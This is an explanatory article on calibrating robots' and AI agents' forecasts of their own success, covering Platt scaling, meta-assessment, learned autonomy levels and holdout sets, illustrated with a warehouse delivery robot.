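> Delivery 212 was reviewed at 14:20. It succeeded, with the parcel measured 20 centimetres from the goal after 57 seconds. The squared error was 0.04 for the first forecast and 0.20 for the second. The assumption about the map failed. Nobody intervened.

A worker measured the distance with a tape instead of relying on the robot's log. The second forecast scored worse than the first, but one run is not enough to tell which forecast is better.

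The review also tests whether the expiry time is right. If the aisle changes once every two hours, a map two or three minutes old should lead to an error on about one delivery in 50. If reviews find errors on one delivery in ten, the aisle changes more often than the manager thought, and forecasts should expire sooner.

### Correcting forecasts with past outcomes

The first report turned a raw forecast of 90 percent into 80 percent. A common way to do this is a logistic mapping with two parameters, *a* and *b*:

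corrected forecast = σ(*a* × logit(*q*) + *b*)

Here *q* is the raw forecast, logit(*q*) is the natural logarithm of the odds *q*/(1 − *q*), and σ turns the result back into a probability. An engineer chooses the *a* and *b* that make the recorded outcomes most likely. If *a* is below 1, the mapping moves extreme forecasts toward the middle. The constant *b* shifts all forecasts up or down.

If the robot's record gives *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.29, a raw forecast of 90 percent becomes 80 percent. The raw forecast means odds of 9 to 1. Halving the logarithm of the odds takes their square root, giving 3 to 1, and adding 0.29 multiplies them by about 1.33, giving 4 to 1, or 80 percent. With the same values, a raw forecast of 50 percent becomes 57 percent. The record needs to be fairly long, because measuring even a single success rate of 80 percent to within five points takes about 250 runs.

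The correction can appear very effective. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a two-parameter correction of this kind, to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews of finished code, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The search for bugs had lowered it only to 0.30.

However, they don't describe using separate tasks to fit and test the correction. GPT's repairs succeeded on 35 of the 100 tasks. On 100 new tasks, even a forecaster who always stated the true success rate would typically be off by about 0.04, so the correction would probably have an error above 0.01. An error that low is also easy to get without any insight into the repairs. Stating 35 percent for each of the original tasks would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.23, better than the 0.40 of the ordinary reviews and the 0.31 of the search for bugs.

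In their household test, Yang and colleagues divided the 100 tasks into five groups, fitted the mapping on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. They fitted a separate mapping for each model and each type of report, since a model may be too confident before a task and less so afterwards. ECE fell for all eight models and all five types of report, though for Claude Haiku 5.5's final verdicts it fell only from 0.0922 to 0.0917.

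On average across the models, the correction lowered ECE from 0.36 to 0.10 for forecasts made before the task and from 0.22 to 0.11 for verdicts given afterwards, so the verdicts were no longer better calibrated than the forecasts. Much of the remaining error may be due to chance, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.10 with 100 forecasts spread evenly over ten groups.

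### What the correction can't do

An increasing mapping keeps forecasts in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. The manager can still benefit from the correction, for example by no longer sending the robot on runs that only seemed worth the risk.

Confidence scores can have a low ECE and still be nearly useless for deciding which reports to check. When Gemini 3.8 Flash reported whether its last action had helped, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. After correction, all its scores fell into one group with an average close to its overall accuracy, so ECE dropped to 0.0003.

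The mapping also stops working when the base rate changes. Suppose temporary staff leave pallets in the aisles in December, and deliveries that used to succeed 80 percent of the time now succeed 60 percent of the time. The robot's model contains no pallets, so the raw forecasts stay at 90 percent and the mapping still turns them into 80 percent. An engineer could fix the mapping by changing *b* alone if failures had become more common but still received the same spread of forecasts as before. Here the new failures get the same high forecasts as successes, so the engineer has to fit both parameters again on December's runs, and the forecasts will be worse at ranking successes above failures than they were. The test by Yang and colleagues doesn't cover this problem, because its fitting and test tasks came from the same pool.

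### Adding information

To rank runs better, an assessor needs information that the original forecast left out. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second assessor to the method that tracks a robot's assumptions. The first assessor predicts success or failure, and the second estimates the probability that this prediction is right. It uses four facts:

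- how closely the present situation resembles the first assessor's training data
- how sure the first assessor is
- how much of the predicted total time or other cost the robot has already used
- how much of the task it has completed

The second assessor combines past runs, a forecast and progress so far. The researchers used separate data sets to train the first assessor, train the second and test both. They tried the method on the simulated maze robot and on a real robot arm arranging blocks.

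| | Maze ECE | Maze AUROC | Arm ECE | Arm AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor | 0.092 | 0.916 | 0.244 | 0.774 |
| First assessor with more training data | 0.039 | 0.985 | 0.171 | 0.886 |
| Second assessor | 0.007 | 0.939 | 0.026 | 0.948 |

Platt scaling matched the second assessor's calibration in the maze but left AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.911. In the table, the first assessor's AUROC measures how well it separates successes from failures, while the second's measures how well it separates right predictions from wrong ones, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An operator can convert the second assessor's output into a chance of success. If the first predicts failure and the second gives a 90 percent chance that this prediction is right, the chance of success is 10 percent. Cao and colleagues don't report how well such combined forecasts rank the runs, and they leave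 the best way to combine the two assessors to future work.

The data may also make the test easier than real use. Each sample is a moment in a run, and the researchers don't say whether moments from the same run appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, the assessors were tested partly on runs they were trained on. The method needs extra training data and a way to measure how much of the task is complete. Measuring this is simple for a robot in an aisle but hard for a coding agent.

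For language-model agents, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, calculate 48 features from the probabilities that a model gave its own tokens throughout a run, such as how its confidence changed from step to step. A simple logistic model turns these features into a chance of success. In cross-validated tests, its AUROC was 0.75 on a set of factual questions and 0.71 on a set of hard science questions, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the best simpler method on each set. On HLE, a still harder set, AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.64, but ECE was 0.03, compared with more than 0.43 for *temperature scaling*. Temperature scaling has no *b*, so it can move a forecast of 90 percent toward 50 percent but never below it, which probably explains its large error on questions that the agents usually got wrong.

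A developer can also retrain the model. On recorded runs of a shopping task, Hathidara tried six ways of rewarding a model for confidence that matched the outcome. AUROC ended between 0.82 and 0.88 with all six and at 0.56 without such a reward, so having the reward mattered much more than its exact formula.

### Combining estimates from different times

Taking the lower of two estimates made at different times is much simpler. Kaddour and colleagues tried the lower, the higher and the average of their coding agents' estimates from before the task and from the ordinary review afterwards. The table gives ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

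| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.35 (0.62) | 0.77 (0.53) | 0.38 (0.64) |
| After | 0.42 (0.58) | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.37 (0.55) |
| Average | 0.37 (0.62) | 0.66 (0.53) | 0.36 (0.57) |
| Lower | 0.32 (0.57) | 0.65 (0.53) | 0.31 (0.54) |
| Higher | 0.44 (0.68) | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.46 (0.65) |

The lower estimate was the best calibrated of the five for all three models, but it didn't rank the repairs better than the estimate made before the task. The researchers say that when the two estimates disagree, the more cautious one is usually correct. That would be true of almost any cautious estimate here, because most of the repairs failed. If both estimates were well calibrated, always taking the lower one would make the report too pessimistic.

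For GPT and Claude, the higher estimate ranked repairs best but was the worst calibrated. Since a logistic mapping can correct calibration but not ranking, a developer might do best to take the higher estimate and then correct its calibration. With only 100 tasks, though, the differences in AUROC could easily be due to chance, and someone who picks the best of five methods after seeing the results will tend to overrate that method.

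Kaddour and colleagues suggest using the estimate made before the task to choose which tasks to give the agent, and the search for bugs to decide whether to accept the result. This avoids having to combine two kinds of evidence into one number, but they haven't tested it.

Agreement between several models isn't reliable evidence of accuracy either. Before the task, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87 percent of the tasks, and these shared predictions were right only 13 percent of the time. When the models searched for bugs in the finished repairs, they agreed on 44 percent, and 38 percent of those predictions were right.

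### Learning from human help

Reports can also draw on how people respond to the machine. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for it. At the lowest level, a person does the job. At the second, the robot asks for approval before acting. At the third, it acts while a person watches, and at the highest, it acts alone. The robot learns from approvals, refusals and takeovers which level is most efficient in each situation, and it needs a person's permission before it tries a level it isn't yet allowed to use.

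In a simulated campus, the robot had to deliver a parcel through doors and across roads. In the first run, it asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. By run 150, it did 87.5 percent alone and left 12.5 percent to a person. It needed roughly 275 human responses to settle on nearly the best levels of autonomy, and roughly 375 in another experiment where the destinations varied. The responses added no work because they came from help that people would have given anyway.

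Basich and colleagues define competence as the optimal level of autonomy given how the person responds. Competence therefore depends on both the robot and the person, and a robot whose supervisor underrates it will count as less competent. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) repeats this point. Overrating the robot is more dangerous, because if the warehouse manager wrongly lets it cross wet floors, it will learn to do so unsupervised. The robot learns what people allow, so the manager still has to compare the robot's forecasts with measured deliveries.

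The method also assumes that people respond consistently and that their habits eventually settle. Even consistent responses can look random to the robot. Suppose it can open doors by pushing but not by pulling, and can't tell the two kinds apart. A supervisor who correctly approves only the push doors will seem to be guessing. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) proposes treating such apparent randomness as a sign that the robot's model is missing something. It also suggests lowering the level of autonomy in every situation that a software change affects, so that the robot has to regain its permissions. The warehouse could do this when an update makes its forecasts outdated.

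### Four tests of a report

Israelsen and colleagues list the four measures that DARPA asked for in its competency programme as coverage, correctness, fidelity and reliability. Assessments made before, during and after a task can test these measures to different degrees.

| Criterion | Question | When people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the report include everything that affects competence? | At all three times, but never completely |
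| Correctness | Does it get the effect of each factor right? | Before, by changing one condition at a time, and after, by replaying runs |
| Fidelity | Are its predictions accurate? | After, over many runs |
| Reliability | Does the machine keep performing at the stated level? | During the deployment, from a series of finished runs |

Before deployment, testers can look for gaps in the list of assumptions by wetting the floor or moving pallets. They can find more gaps during runs, from alarms that match no listed assumption, and afterwards, by reviewing failures. A factor that has never varied, such as the lighting, can still be missing from the list without anyone noticing.

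Fidelity and reliability are easy to confuse. A robot that forecasts 30 percent and succeeds 30 percent of the time has high fidelity, even though it is bad at the job. To test reliability, the manager might look at the last 50 deliveries with a forecast of 80 percent, of which about 40 should have succeeded. If the forecasts were right, the chance of 33 or fewer successes would be only about 1.4 percent, so a result that low is a good reason to suspect that something has changed.

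DARPA's programme was to judge the accuracy of the machine's reports rather than how people perceive them, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*. Israelsen and colleagues say the measures were for machines that didn't use the reports to improve their own performance. In a working warehouse, people and machines do act on the reports, which makes the reports harder to score.

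### When a report changes the outcome

Suppose the robot correctly forecasts a 50 percent chance of on-time arrival for each of 100 parcels. The manager reads the forecasts and has someone clear the aisle, and 90 parcels arrive on time. A reviewer compares the forecasts with the outcomes and concludes that the forecasts were 40 points too low, so next month the robot forecasts 90 percent. The manager now leaves the aisle alone, and only about 50 parcels arrive on time.

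*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem with medical risk scores. One score estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women with high scores are more likely to take aspirin, so fewer of them fall ill. If researchers update the score using these women's outcomes, it will underestimate the risk for similar women in future.

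Repeated updates may settle, but not necessarily on the right answer. In another example from the paper, a patient has a 50 percent risk without treatment and a 10 percent risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. The score can settle at 30 percent, which leads doctors to give a milder treatment, and the risk stays at 30 percent. The score then matches the outcomes even though the patient gets too little treatment.

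The proposed remedy is a *holdout set*, a random sample of cases in which nobody uses the score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) compares this to a clinical trial. In the warehouse, the software could hide the forecast for one delivery in ten, chosen at random, and store it for the review. Those deliveries would show how well the robot performs when nobody acts on the forecast. If the manager normally gives deliveries with low forecasts to a person, the robot would still have to attempt those in the holdout set, or nobody would learn whether the low forecasts were right.

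Deliveries where the manager saw the forecast and did nothing can't replace the random sample. Most had high forecasts, and when the forecast was low, the manager may have noticed that the aisle was clearing.

Deliveries in the holdout set lose the benefit of the forecast, but if the set is too small, the correction is unreliable. With 100 held-out deliveries and a true success rate of 50 percent, the measured rate could easily be ten points off. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with a well-chosen holdout size the total loss grows only as *N*^(2/3), where *N* is the number of cases, so a thousand times as many deliveries would mean only a hundred times the loss. They argue that a holdout set can be the more ethical choice, because it limits the harm from missing forecasts to a small group, while a badly updated score harms everyone who relies on it.

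That argument is harder to accept if a hidden warning could lead to an injury. The manager could instead ask for two forecasts, such as 50 percent if nobody acts and 90 percent if someone clears the aisle, and record which action followed. Each outcome would count only toward the forecast for the action taken. This avoids crediting the robot with an improvement that came from clearing the aisle. But if the manager clears the aisle every time the forecast is low, the review will never test what would have happened in those cases if nobody had acted.
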